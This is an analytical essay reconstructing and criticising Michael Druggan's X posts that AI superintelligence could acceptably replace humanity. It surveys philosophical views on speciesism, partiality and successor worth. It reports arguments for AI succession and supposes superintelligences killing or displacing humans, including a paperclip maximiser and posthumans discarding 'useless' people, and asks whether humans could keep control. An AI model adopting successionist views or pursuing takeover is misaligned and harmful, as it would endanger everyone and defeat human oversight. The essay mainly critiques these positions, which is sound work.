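# Michael Druggan's argument that AI could acceptably replace humanity

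## What Druggan said and the argument it implies

Michael Druggan is an AI engineer who worked at xAI, the company Elon Musk founded. In short posts on X, he has said that humanity can hand over to a more intelligent successor, and that creating this successor is worth the risk of human extinction.

The successor would be a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. People on X mostly write ASI, for artificial superintelligence. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online introduction to the subject, defines a superintelligence more loosely as a mind "much more intelligent than any human", and adds that people mostly use the word for hypothetical future AIs. Both definitions concern only ability, so a superintelligence could be kind or cruel, and it could have a rich inner life or none.

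AI successionism is the view that AI taking humanity's place would be acceptable or good. Accepting this and welcoming it are different attitudes, since a person can accept the end of humanity for the sake of something else without being pleased about it. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* (2025), a digest of a Wall Street Journal essay, describes being unworried about AI pushing humanity aside as a niche position in the AI world, but one with influential believers. The computer scientist Richard Sutton is one of them, and the market researcher Daniel Faggella organises symposia on what a "worthy successor" would be. Both have explained their reasons at some length. Druggan made his case in a handful of posts, most of them a sentence or two long, so anyone assessing it has to supply part of the argument.

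### The exchange on X

The main exchange is preserved in the comments under Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI* (2026), an instalment of a weekly newsletter. One reader vaguely remembered Druggan saying that it would be good if a superintelligence killed us, because it would be the successor species. While looking for that post, the reader found an exchange on X, linked to it and copied it out. X numbers its posts by time of posting, and the number in the link corresponds to March 24, 2026, though some of the exchange may be older.

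The copy of the conversation starts partway through, with Druggan telling someone, "it won't and that's ok." The copy doesn't show what "it" refers to, but the next reply was about staying alive, so the subject was probably whether humanity would survive, or whether a superintelligence would let it. Druggan added that humanity could "pass the torch" to whatever becomes "the new most intelligent species" in the known universe.

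The torch metaphor suggests that humanity's exit matters little as long as what it carries continues, but Druggan does not name what that is. The only quality he mentions is intelligence, which he treats as a ranking. Humans are the most intelligent species now, something else will be later, and the torch goes to whichever ranks highest. He also calls the AI a species, which places it in our line of descent and makes its arrival sound like another event in natural history. He does not say how the handover would happen. Humanity could dwindle in comfort over centuries, or the new species could kill everyone in an afternoon, though "pass the torch" would be an odd way to describe the killing.

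Someone answered, "I would prefer my child to live." Druggan replied, "Selfish tbh" (to be honest).

This post sounds the worst of them, and it is also the hardest to build an argument on, because it is two words long and may be partly meant to provoke. Taken at face value, the charge is still strange, because a parent who wants a child to live is asking for something on another person's behalf, which most people would call devotion. The charge makes sense only if "my child" counts as part of the parent's own side, and the parent is putting that side's interests ahead of something bigger. Others think along similar lines. According to the Journal's essay, as quoted by Slashdot, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had been hearing at AI conferences that people with children become excessively committed to the human species.

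A third person then suggested to Druggan that he saw human replacement and extinction as an upside. He denied it, writing that "in my ideal future humans coexist peacefully with ASI." He did not think extinction was "an upside in and of itself", but he believed "the superintelligence is of such great value its a risk worth taking."

The view the reader remembered, that it would be good for us to be killed, is stronger than the one the reader found. Druggan explicitly ranks coexistence, where humans survive alongside superintelligence, above replacement, where only superintelligence survives. It is less clear where he would rank a future in which humans survive and nobody builds superintelligence. If he thought replacement was better than that, he would hardly see building superintelligence as a risk, since even the bad outcome would be better than not building it. His use of the word "risk"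 suggests that he counts extinction as a real loss which something else outweighs, but "That's ok" suggests that he doesn't count it as much of a loss.

Both posts could be sincere. Someone might think that human extinction would be a pity, that the universe would be in good hands anyway, and that the pity is no reason to hold back. Or he may have softened his view when a stranger put it to him bluntly. A charitable reconstruction should start from the clarification, because it is his most careful statement and he made it to correct a misreading.

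### The remark about human control

Mowshowitz had not quoted any of this in the newsletter itself. At the very end, he had quoted a separate remark by Druggan about whether humans stay in control once superintelligence is here. It appeared under a heading about people who are not as worried about AI killing everyone, and Mowshowitz introduced it by saying that he likes to "issue periodic reminders that people like this exist." Readers went on to quote one clause of the remark, about superintelligence, that "a non-benevolent one probably just kills us."

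The first reader to take this up was confused by the hostility, because Mowshowitz seemed to find the remark obviously terrible and the reader found it obviously sensible. The reader questioned whether humans should keep making the consequential decisions about economic policy and legal frameworks if they coexist with radical superintelligence. If there are many superintelligences, the economy will presumably change at their speed, and having "excruciatingly slow humans" in charge of it looked unworkable to the reader. If there is only one, the reader could imagine good futures in which it enforces a few hard limits, such as a ban on building rivals, and otherwise leaves people a great deal of freedom, but would not really call that human control. On this view, Druggan was describing what any world with superintelligence would be like, which leaves open whether such a world is desirable.

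Another reader replied that losing control is sharply different from delegating it. People who delegate control to a superintelligence can still grow, become superintelligent themselves at their own pace, and eventually take charge of meaningful resources again. In the reader's view, people who lose control no longer have that option, even if nobody kills them.

This seems right as far as it goes, and another part of the same newsletter helps make it more precise. The writer Dean Ball had objected to the phrase "loss of control", arguing that the modern world is already full of systems that act without us and that nobody fully understands. Mowshowitz answered with the example of the investment firm BlackRock. Hardly anyone has a say in how it invests, but it would stop buying houses if a government told it to, so humans control it in the sense that matters. By that test, a slow species could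 control a fast economy that it neither managed nor understood, provided that an order to stop still worked. The defence of Druggan therefore shows that humans could not run such a world day to day, but not that they would have to give up the power to stop it.

It is harder to say whether people could keep a brake working on something far cleverer than they are, and Mowshowitz is not optimistic. Asked how governance of superintelligence should work, he says that by default either there is none or the superintelligence does the governing. This forecast is close to Druggan's.

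The control remark is poor evidence of what Druggan wants, because the people most frightened of superintelligence also think it would probably kill us. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of them, holds that if anyone builds it on the current path then everyone dies, and Yudkowsky concludes that governments need a treaty to stop it. Someone can agree with the clause that readers quoted and still campaign for a ban. The reader who knew Druggan's other posts made roughly this point, saying that the remark is sensible without context but sounds worse from a man who seems to add, under his breath, that being killed would be fine. That objection depends entirely on the context. The reconstruction below is therefore based on the torch exchange, and takes from the control remark only that Druggan knows a superintelligence might be hostile.

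### The argument in four premises

Put in order, and with the gaps filled, the posts suggest something like this:

1. A being's worth does not depend on its being human.
2. Preferring humans to a more valuable successor is therefore a bias, and should not decide the matter.
3. Superintelligence would have very great value.
4. That value justifies risking human extinction.

Therefore, building superintelligence is acceptable even if it replaces us.

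Druggan stated the last two premises almost word for word in his clarification. He also more or less stated the conclusion when he said "that's ok" about humanity not lasting. But he left out most of the reasoning a sceptical listener would need to accept it.

The premise that worth does not depend on being human is an inference, since Druggan never states it. It fits the torch line, where humans hold their place by being the most intelligent and would lose it to something more intelligent, and it is hard to see how anyone could call replacement acceptable while thinking that only humans count. The word "speciesist" does not appear in the exchange either; Druggan's word was "selfish". Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, famously called Musk a speciesist in an argument about digital minds, meaning someone who gives a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. Using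 Page's word for Druggan's view could attribute to him philosophical ideas he did not express.

The premise about bias rests entirely on that word, so Druggan at most half stated it. He was talking to one parent about one child. Extending the premise to the whole human species assumes that he would say the same to a childless person who simply wanted there to be people in a thousand years. He probably would, but preferring your own child is different from preferring your own species, and an argument against one may not apply to the other.

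Druggan states the premise about value himself, but he says only how large the value is ("such great value"). He doesn't explain what it consists in, and the posts give no hint beyond the phrase about intelligence. His wording does ascribe the value to the superintelligence, rather than to benefits it might bring, such as curing diseases or making everyone rich.

This affects how much of the argument he needs. Plenty of people would accept some risk of extinction for the sake of humans, because they expect a superintelligence that goes well to do enormous good for people. One commenter under the newsletter went further and argued that humanity is already collapsing, with near-extinction several years off, and that human disempowerment is the only way out. Someone who reasons like this can think that only humans matter. They need the premises about benefits and risk, but not the two about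 species and bias. If Druggan had written only the clarification, one could just about read him this way too.

The torch line rules out reading Druggan as only accepting a risk for humanity's sake. A gambler who bets the house for his family's sake would not say that losing it is ok because someone more intelligent will live there, but Druggan says something like this about humanity. To say it, he has to think that a world with superintelligence and no humans would still have much of what is worth having. His argument therefore requires that worth not depend on being human, and it needs some answer to people who would rather keep the humans.

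The conclusion also contains two claims. The first is that building superintelligence is acceptable given the risk, and the second is that replacement would be acceptable if it came. The second does not follow from the first, since a patient can think an operation is worth the risk without thinking it would be fine to die from it. The second claim makes Druggan a successionist, though one of the milder ones, since he would rather we survived.

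The argument also requires that the superintelligence that replaces us be one of the valuable ones, which none of the four premises establishes. In his clarification, Druggan refers to "the superintelligence" as if there were only one kind and its value came with its intelligence. But in his remark about control, he distinguishes benevolent superintelligences from the others, and he expects the others to kill us. The argument therefore needs the non-benevolent kind to be worth dying for, and he has not said why it would be.

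## Whether worth depends on being human, and whether preferring humans is selfish

Even if the successor were sure to be benevolent, Druggan would still need his first two premises, which are that worth does not depend on being human and that preferring humans is therefore a bias. People tend to accept or reject these premises together, partly because the word "speciesism" seems to cover both.

### The charge of speciesism

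The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in the 1970s, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. *Science and Speciesism* quotes Singer's definition of it as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of other species. Under Singer's alternative, equal consideration, comparable interests count equally, whoever has them. This doesn't require treating everyone alike, since a pig has no interest in voting. But if a burn would hurt a pig as much as a person, the pig's species is no reason to care less about its pain. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer describes the usual disregard for animals as parallel, in important respects, to racism and sexism.

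Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" during an argument about machines at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times account whose sources included two of the guests. Page had said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk had replied that in that case we were doomed.

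Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the quarrel to a party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. But Musk dated it to 2015 when he testified in April 2026, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). He also told the court that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, exists because of the insult.

Page's charge of speciesism differs somewhat from Singer's, because Singer was defending animals that already exist and suffer, while Page was defending digital minds that nobody had built. A digital mind that doesn't exist has no interests for Musk to ignore. Letting the best intelligence win also has little to do with Singer's principle of equal consideration, which protects the losers of a competition as much as the winners. That principle gives full weight to every human's interest in staying alive,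 so a person can reject speciesism completely and still think it monstrous to kill eight billion people to make room for something else. Musk would have deserved the label if he had said that a digital mind's pain wouldn't matter, but he said that the machines would destroy humanity.

### Same mind, different material

The best case for premise 1 starts with a thought experiment. Suppose a scan shows that your neighbour of twenty years runs on silicon. She has the same memories and the same fear of dying as before. Nobody would conclude that it was now acceptable to kill her. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) discusses a larger version of the case, used by the philosopher Julian Savulescu: half of the human population turns out to be silicon-based, and we probably wouldn't be very bothered. If silicon makes no difference to your neighbour's worth, it is hard to see why it would make a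 difference to the worth of an AI with the same experiences and capacities. Whether any AI has them is a separate question.

Grau defends the moral importance of being human, and he accepts the verdict about the silicon people. He replies that "human being", in the sense that matters morally, is the everyday idea of our own kind rather than a biological term, and that the silicon people would fall under it. The reply is fair, and it limits what the example can prove, because your neighbour has shared our life and a superintelligence might share almost none of it.

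The philosopher Shelly Kagan, who wrote "What's Wrong with Speciesism?", has an example that seems to avoid the problem. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a blog report of his lecture of the same name, recounts his point that Superman belongs to another species and no one thinks he matters less. But Superman grew up in Kansas, so Grau could count him as one of us too. A better test is a thinking creature with nothing human about it, in agony on a planet we will never visit. Its agony still seems bad, and we don't need to know whether it resembles us to say so.

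Grau need not deny this, since he allows that a nonhuman animal could have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's. He claims only that being human is one of the things that can count. Druggan can accept this claim, because his argument requires that a world without humans could contain a great deal that matters, and it could if other kinds of being can matter too.

But it does not follow from premise 1 that a cleverer being matters more. Kagan thinks most of us are personists, who give higher status to persons, roughly rational and self-aware beings, than to other sentient creatures. (He extends some of this status to humans who could have been persons but are not. McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, objects that this category covers few cases as Kagan draws it, and that widening it has implausible implications about abortion and some animals.) A personist can treat personhood as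 a threshold, so that everyone above it counts equally, or as a scale with no top. On the threshold view, a superintelligence would count the same as any other person. It would outrank us only on the scale, which also ranks people against each other. Savulescu accepts the scale and concedes that on his view "smarter people DO have more of a right to live." Passing the torch to the most intelligent species raises the question of whether the most intelligent people also have a stronger claim than others.

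The views of Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for attacking speciesism, support a good reply to ranking beings by intelligence. A toothache doesn't hurt less because the person who has it is less intelligent. If equal pains count equally, a superintelligence's pains would not count for more than ours just because it is smarter. This gives humans some protection against being ranked below it.

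The same confusion of equal worth with greater worth appears in an argument Slashdot quotes from the Wall Street Journal's essay. According to the essay, people untroubled by extinction hold that silicon and biology are merely different substrates, and that biological consciousness is worth no more than the digital kind. If so, wiping out humanity would be no less terrible than before, and wiping out a digital population would be equally terrible.

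### Moral status and partiality

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because premise 1 is about moral status and premise 2 is about partiality. A being with moral status matters for its own sake, and everyone has obligations to it. Partiality is the extra weight a person gives to those close to them, so it varies with who is choosing. A woman who sits up all night with her sick son, and not with the equally sick boy across the street, doesn't think the other boy is worth less. Reminding her that the boys have the same moral status would not change whom she sits with. Similarly, someone can believe that a conscious AI would matter as much as a human and still side with humans.

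Bernard Williams defended siding with humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He argued that human beings are more important *to us*, even if they aren't more important in an absolute sense. He thought there was no cosmic scale for measuring a species' importance. According to a description of his lecture on the subject in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he accused his critics of trying "to project human attitudes onto the universe."

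He then pressed the same point against anyone who wants to replace "human" with a list of qualities such as sentience and rationality. If those qualities matter because we value them, we value being human too. If they are simply better, he asked, from whose point of view? Landymore makes a similar complaint in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* about successionists, who treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone while assuming that intelligent beings have an important role in the cosmos. Druggan's torch metaphor has the same difficulty, since it is unclear who cares about the relay apart from the runners.

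Savulescu answers that nobody needs a cosmic order to think that pain is bad. We disapprove of pain because it is bad, and it would not become harmless if we stopped disapproving. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* contain a related objection, that humans who deny their own special importance are also judging from a human point of view. These replies seem right, and they support premise 1 because they explain how a nonhuman's suffering can give us reasons. But they don't support premise 2, because a person can have reasons that come from a stranger's pain and others that come from loyalty, and the first don't cancel the second.

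Williams tested loyalty to our species with a case very close to Druggan's. Aliens who are smarter and better than we are arrive and conclude that the universe would improve if they removed either our prejudices or us. Williams suspected that his opponents might collaborate with the aliens. He thought humans who resisted would be acting on an ethical idea they already have, "loyalty to, or identity with, one's species", much as a people might resist a conqueror who promised to assimilate them into something superior.

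Savulescu says self-interest could justify resistance, because it can give people reason to abandon a moral duty. On this view, Druggan's word "selfish" would be roughly accurate, but hardly a criticism. Grau objects that Williams had asked a different question, which was whether resistance could be *morally* justified.

Singer accepts the challenge. He says we should set aside tribal instinct and answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right." But he accepts our removal only where a fair-minded, well-informed judge finds no alternative, and only to avoid much greater injustice and misery. Druggan's case differs on both counts. We could choose not to build the AI, and he wants to build it to gain something of great value rather than to prevent something terrible. A philosopher could therefore side with the aliens and still reject Druggan's position.

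A racist can make the same appeal to loyalty that Williams makes, and people have excused many wrongs by saying "they matter more to us." Williams noticed that racists usually offer rationalisations, such as false claims about intelligence, while "it's a human being" seems to serve as a reason by itself. Savulescu replies that a racist could stop offering the rationalisations, and this would hardly improve racism. Williams conceded that the difference doesn't prove his preference for humans innocent.

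A more useful question is what a given loyalty permits. A father may spend his savings on his daughter's operation, but he may not take a kidney from someone else's daughter for her. Similarly, loyalty to humans could not excuse torturing conscious AIs, and perhaps could not excuse switching them off for convenience. But refusing to create a successor takes nothing from anyone who exists, so it is more like spending the savings than taking the kidney. The case would be harder if the AIs already existed and only one side could survive.

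### The parent and the child

The parent who answered Druggan wanted something for the child, so "selfish" can mean at most "partial" here. The parent would be literally selfish only if they wanted the child to live for their own benefit, such as company in old age, and nothing in the exchange suggests that.

Partiality is sometimes a fault. A judge should not hear her own son's case, and a health minister should not send all the vaccine to his home town. Their jobs require them to treat everyone alike, while a parent's role more or less requires favoring their own child. But even a parent could go too far. If saving one child meant withholding a cure from a million others, most people would understand the parent's wish and still give the cure to the million.

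Druggan may have had something like this in mind, with the superintelligence in place of the million children. But the children are alive and ill, while the superintelligence does not exist yet.

The parent's reason for wanting the child to live doesn't depend on being a parent. The child has an interest in living, which a childless stranger has every reason to respect, and the stranger couldn't be accused of favouritism. Parental love adds force to a claim the child already has. Calling the parent selfish therefore doesn't show that the parent is being unreasonable. To show that, Druggan would have to establish that something outweighs the child's claim, which requires premises 3 and 4.

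Suppose that a conscious AI has been running for ten years, has friends and half-finished projects, and wants to go on. Its owners plan to erase it because they need the hardware for a newer model, which will be cleverer and will enjoy itself more. Most people who accept this description of the old AI will feel that erasing it wrongs it, and that the new model's superior qualities do little to excuse this. Yet no human life is at stake, and someone hearing the story has no personal tie to either machine. If the erasure seems wrong, the objection to replacement rests on what we owe to a being that already exists and wants to continue, not on its species, and it doesn't require partiality.

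The reaction could be misleading, since giving the AI friends and projects in the story makes it sound human. Someone could also deny that the erasure is wrong. But if a better successor is reason enough to destroy its predecessor, the same rule applies to the superintelligence that replaced us. It would be no more secure than we were, and might be replaced as soon as the next model is ready.

This example rules out killing. It has less force against a gentle handover in which no one is killed, people have fewer children, the last humans die old and content, and AIs carry on. Love for one's own child also gives limited reason to object, because nobody now alive knows the people who would otherwise exist in a thousand years. Some people feel no closer to those distant humans than to distant AIs.

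### Keeping what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a reason to regret even the gentle handover. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. He describes two ways of valuing a thing that don't depend only on how much value it has or what type. People can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, which is why a museum might refuse to swap a Vermeer for a slightly better painting. Or they can value it for its special relation to them, as someone values a grandmother's ring.

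Valuing the grandmother's ring is partiality, but valuing the Vermeer isn't, because a stranger who has never been to the museum can see the point of keeping it. If humanity is valuable in the same way, then a being with no ties to us, including a superintelligence, would have some reason to want us preserved. That reason isn't speciesist, because it would also apply to an old forest or the ten-year-old AI.

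The obvious reply is that Cohen's bias protects too much. *Homo erectus* could have objected to us on the same grounds. The bias also counts against replacing any decent old building with a better one, and a world that always followed it would never improve. Cohen does not say that we should always follow it. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him asking readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honour this truth when it conflicts with others. That makes the view easier to believe but less useful against Druggan, who thinks that the value to be gained is enormous. Cohen's bias would require a successor to be more than slightly better than us, but it doesn't specify how much better.

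Other philosophers have tried to explain Cohen's examples without a special bias. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so they seem bound to accept any swap that increases value. According to *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021), they can still count historical significance as part of a thing's value, which would make a perfect copy of the Vermeer worth less than the original. Humanity would then have a value that no successor could reproduce, because only one species could be the one that started civilization here, though a large enough gain could still outweigh that value.

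Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, appeals instead to psychology. We become attached to the things that make up our lives, and breaking attachments hurts, so we have a reason to favour a thing that someone is attached to over a thing that no one is. This reason doesn't protect everything, since not everything has someone attached to it. Oddly, though, it would count more against a slow handover to AI, which would grieve anyone who still cared about there being people, than against a quick massacre, which would leave nobody to grieve. The stronger objection to a massacre is anyway the victims' own claim to go on living.

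### Two accusations of bias

Some people on each side try to explain away the other side's view. Jaron Lanier, who disagrees with the successionists he meets, told the Journal that AI researchers often discussed the successionist view at dinners and parties. He said successionists feel that people "are infested with a reprehensible mind virus" that makes them favour humans over AI, and that the right thing to do is get out of the way.

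Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has a theory about why successionism spreads. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, and they also want to think of themselves as good. The conflict makes them uncomfortable, and so do sadness at becoming obsolete and a wish to be on the winning side of history. Ideas that relieve this discomfort tend to catch on, whether or not they are true. Successionism relieves it well because it presents the feared outcome as noble and the people building AI as heroes. No one has to design it, since people recombine ideas already in circulation, such as contempt for human failings and faith in progress, and repeat the combinations that feel right.

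The theory is plausible, and an engineer at an AI company is the sort of person it describes. But Druggan's posts give no sign that he is soothing his conscience, and one reader of Kulveit's essay objected that many successionists never felt the fear or sadness. Another pointed out that one could explain the worry that AI will kill everyone in the same way, because people who hold it may enjoy feeling that they know an important secret.

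Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but his explanation of its spread doesn't rely on that, and he gives his arguments against it separately. When readers pressed him, he added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes. Savulescu comes fairly close, though. He wrote that we might have reason to save or create beings far superior to us "rather than continue the human line", and he based this on an argument about moral status.

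Such explanations can still affect how much a belief's popularity counts as evidence for it. If AI researchers would find successionism attractive even if it were false, then its popularity among them is poor evidence that it is true. Evolution would probably have given us the feeling that humanity must go on whether or not that feeling was correct, so the fact that nearly everyone has it is poor evidence too. But an evolutionary origin doesn't show that the feeling is mistaken, since evolution also gave us our horror of pain, and pain really is bad.

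Another problem with the "mind virus" charge is that anyone who calls attachment to humans a bias has already assumed that a fair judge would choose the AI. A preference is only a bias if it departs from what a fair judge would choose.

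## What would make a superintelligence a worthwhile successor

Whether a fair judge would choose the AI depends on what the AI is like, and Druggan says very little about that. In the posts on record, the only qualification he gives for a successor is being "the new most intelligent species". He doesn't require it to be conscious, happy or kind. His remark about control does separate benevolent superintelligences from the rest, but he was predicting how they would treat us, not saying which ones deserve to inherit the world.

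Druggan may be assuming that a superintelligence would have valuable qualities besides intelligence. People naturally picture one as a wiser version of a clever person, with the same curiosity and inner life, and a being like that could well have great value. Premise 3, that superintelligence would be very valuable, is fairly safe if intelligence reliably brings those qualities with it.

### Intelligence and goals

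The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, so an agent can be superbly intelligent and still have silly or horrible ends.

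The usual illustration is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander (2024) describes such a machine killing everyone and turning the rest of the galaxy into paperclips. It isn't conscious, makes no art, and does no science except the kind that improves paperclip production. It erases all records of human history to use their atoms. It would also be the most intelligent thing in the known universe, so it would meet Druggan's only stated qualification.

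Many people find it hard to believe that a superintelligence would keep a trivial goal such as making paperclips. In *Dr. Mike Israetel returns to debate*, the exercise scientist Mike Israetel, debating Shapira, doubted that something so wise, which had read every book, would stay stuck with such a desire. The standard answer is that the machine could perhaps change its desire but would have no reason to. It would judge the change by its current goals, and by those goals a future with fewer paperclips is worse. Similarly, a mother would turn down a pill that made her stop loving her son, even if she believed she would be happier afterwards.

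Israetel's doubt is stronger if there are moral truths and anyone who fully understands them is motivated by them. A superintelligence might then arrive at good goals by reasoning, as it would arrive at good physics. Some philosophers believe this, but it is risky to rely on, given how many clever and well-read people have done terrible things.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. It doesn't imply that a real superintelligence would have random goals, and one trained on human writing might pick up many human concerns. But Druggan attaches the value to superintelligence as such, and he is wrong about that if a worthless superintelligence could exist.

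### Whether anyone is there

Even a civilisation with admirable goals might contain no conscious beings. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a society more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, in which no being is conscious or has any significant welfare. He calls it "a Disneyland without children". It could come about without anyone intending harm. If unconscious programs did most work more cheaply than conscious minds, competition would favour them, and the conscious minds would gradually disappear.

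Alexander thinks that erasing consciousness from the universe would be a loss, "maybe a total loss". Lavazza and Vilaça, in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), hold that humans have absolute value as "sentient, conscious and rational entities". They suggest that if we were threatened with extinction, it might help to envision a successor that could pass this value on. An AI that experiences nothing could pass on at most the rationality, not the sentience or consciousness.

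The essay *Alignment and succession* explains why this is easy to miss. Someone who sees the beauty of mathematics has evidence that a mind looking at mathematics is valuable, but it doesn't follow that mathematics would be valuable with no one looking. Intelligence is similar, since the intelligence we admire belongs to people who enjoy working things out or use it to help others.

The philosopher G. E. Moore thought that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody saw either. Someone who felt the same about intelligence could say that an unconscious civilisation would have some value because it would prove deep theorems and build astonishing machines. But Druggan needs enough value to make up for the loss of every human life, and theorems that nobody enjoys seem unlikely to provide it.

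Knowing which AIs are conscious would help, but people in the industry disagree even about present ones. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, while Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. Neither position settles whether a superintelligence would be conscious. Alexander says that if we are lucky, consciousness comes with information processing in general, and anything clever enough to outcompete us will have it, but if we are unlucky, it comes with only a few kinds of information processing.

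Asking an AI whether it feels joy or pain may not settle the question, because a model trained on human writing has learned how people describe these feelings and could describe them fluently whether or not it had them. If humanity mistakenly handed over to a system that felt nothing, there would be no one left to regret it.

### Four outcomes

Premise 3 therefore covers several different futures, which are worth keeping apart:

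1. Coexistence of humans and superintelligence.
2. Replacement by conscious AI that leads good lives.
3. Replacement by conscious AI that suffers or pursues worthless ends.
4. Replacement by AI that experiences nothing.

Druggan says his ideal is coexistence. Read literally, his line about the torch covers all three kinds of replacement, because the AI is the most intelligent species in each. He was probably imagining a conscious successor that lives well, since "species" suggests something alive and a torch suggests that something worthwhile carries on. But he never says this, or that the other two kinds would be failures.

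The line between good and worthless lives is unclear. If the paperclip machine is conscious and loves its work, and enjoyment is all that makes a life good, then a galaxy full of such machines is an excellent outcome. Anyone who thinks a good life also needs friendship, understanding or meaningful achievement would consider it a waste. An AI in constant pain is an easier case, because on almost any view that future would be worse than an empty universe.

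Whether a superintelligence is conscious matters much less if humans are still around. An unconscious one that cured diseases and otherwise left people alone would be fine, because people could enjoy the results. But it would be a terrible successor, because no one would be left to enjoy them.

### What others ask of a successor

Besides intelligence, Alexander wants the successors to be conscious, to be distinct individuals rather than a hive mind, and to care about art, science and philosophy. He notes that any goal would bring some curiosity with it, since even an AI that only makes paperclips needs to understand physics. But music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and ruthless optimisation for a single goal could remove it. In his optimistic story, the AIs still make art, though it is as far beyond us as *Ulysses* would be beyond a caveman.

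The demand for individuals is the least convincing of these, because it isn't obvious why one vast contented mind would be worth less than a billion small ones. Alexander adds a final condition of a different kind, saying he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to replace us by force. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth, and says that if the aliens want that, "they're not as superior to us as they think".

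Alexander's condition is a problem for Druggan, who expects a non-benevolent superintelligence to kill us, because killing us would show that it was an unworthy successor. But the condition may be too strict. Many people descend from conquerors who did monstrous things, and their lives are still worth living. Similarly, killing everyone would be a terrible wrong, but it would not make everything that came afterwards worthless.

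In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the writer Erik Hoel sets a stricter condition: whether we should grant the future moral worth depends on whether we can recognise it as human. He asks what murder would mean to a digital mind that can make endless copies of itself. As a test of worth, this seems too narrow, since a caveman's failure to understand *Ulysses* doesn't make the book any worse. It works better as a warning that people who can't tell whether a successor's life is good are in no position to approve of it replacing them.

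Daniel Faggella wants humans to hand over control eventually, but only once the successor is worthy. Landymore quotes him saying that the eternal locus of moral value will not be "opposable thumbs". He calls what matters "potentia", a word he made up. *Alignment and succession* suggests that he probably needed a new word because the existing terms don't work as goals to maximise. On one standard definition of complexity, the most complex possible universe is random noise, and the universe with the greatest entropy is a thin cloud of gas. The essay adds that "intelligence" avoids this problem only because nobody can define it mathematically.

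One reader of the essay, defending Faggella, takes potentia to mean life growing more complex in a way that respects individual humans. Another imagines a succession that doesn't aim to maximise anything. In fifty years, people might know a particular AI well, find it compassionate, poetic and wise, and prefer it as a descendant to biological children. This is the most appealing case for a successor in the debate. Unlike Druggan's argument, it requires that people know the AI first and that nobody has tricked or addicted them into the preference.

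Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, told the Wall Street Journal that he thinks our replacement would be OK if humans really were keeping the universe from becoming as good as possible. This condition is about humans rather than the AI, and it is stricter than it sounds, because a few billion people on one planet need not hold back a civilisation that has the rest of the galaxy. If they don't, Sutton has given no reason to replace them. He also doesn't say what the best universe would contain.

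Elon Musk's position is harder to classify because his tone has changed. In 2014, he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", according to Arena's *The Silicon Man*. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. On October 5, 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". According to Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus called this terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines.

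The post does not quite say that, since a bootloader can do its job and survive. In an interview released on December 1, Musk repeated that humans might be only a bootloader, but said that he was still on humanity's side and that ideally superintelligent AI would watch over us, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of excerpts, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026).

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz had already concluded that Musk would be content so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. Mowshowitz wouldn't call him a successionist "per se", because Musk would still prefer humans to survive, but adds that "he's not all that torn up about it". The description would fit Druggan almost as well, except for the requirement that the AIs be conscious.

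Musk says that understanding the universe takes intelligence and, he thinks, consciousness too. If so, a superintelligence that understood things would have to be conscious, and the advanced civilisation without conscious beings that Bostrom describes could not exist. But Musk says this in passing and gives no argument for it. A program can predict an eclipse without being conscious, and it is unclear at what point better prediction would require consciousness.

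### Whether coexistence would last

Druggan's preferred outcome avoids most of these difficulties if it is stable, but the philosopher Émile Torres thinks it isn't. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes a "coexistence view", which welcomes a superior new species but not the end of ours, from a "replacement view", which accepts both. Torres rejects both views and considers the first a fantasy. Torres argues that once "posthumans" (AIs or people who had turned themselves into software) ran the world, ordinary humans would contribute nothing to its science, economy or politics. We would still use land and energy that the posthumans could put to better use, and Torres sees no reason why they would keep us when we were "useless and in the way".

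Humans could try to stay useful by merging with the machines. Torres reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman considers this our only way to survive, but Alexander doubts that it would work for long. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing.

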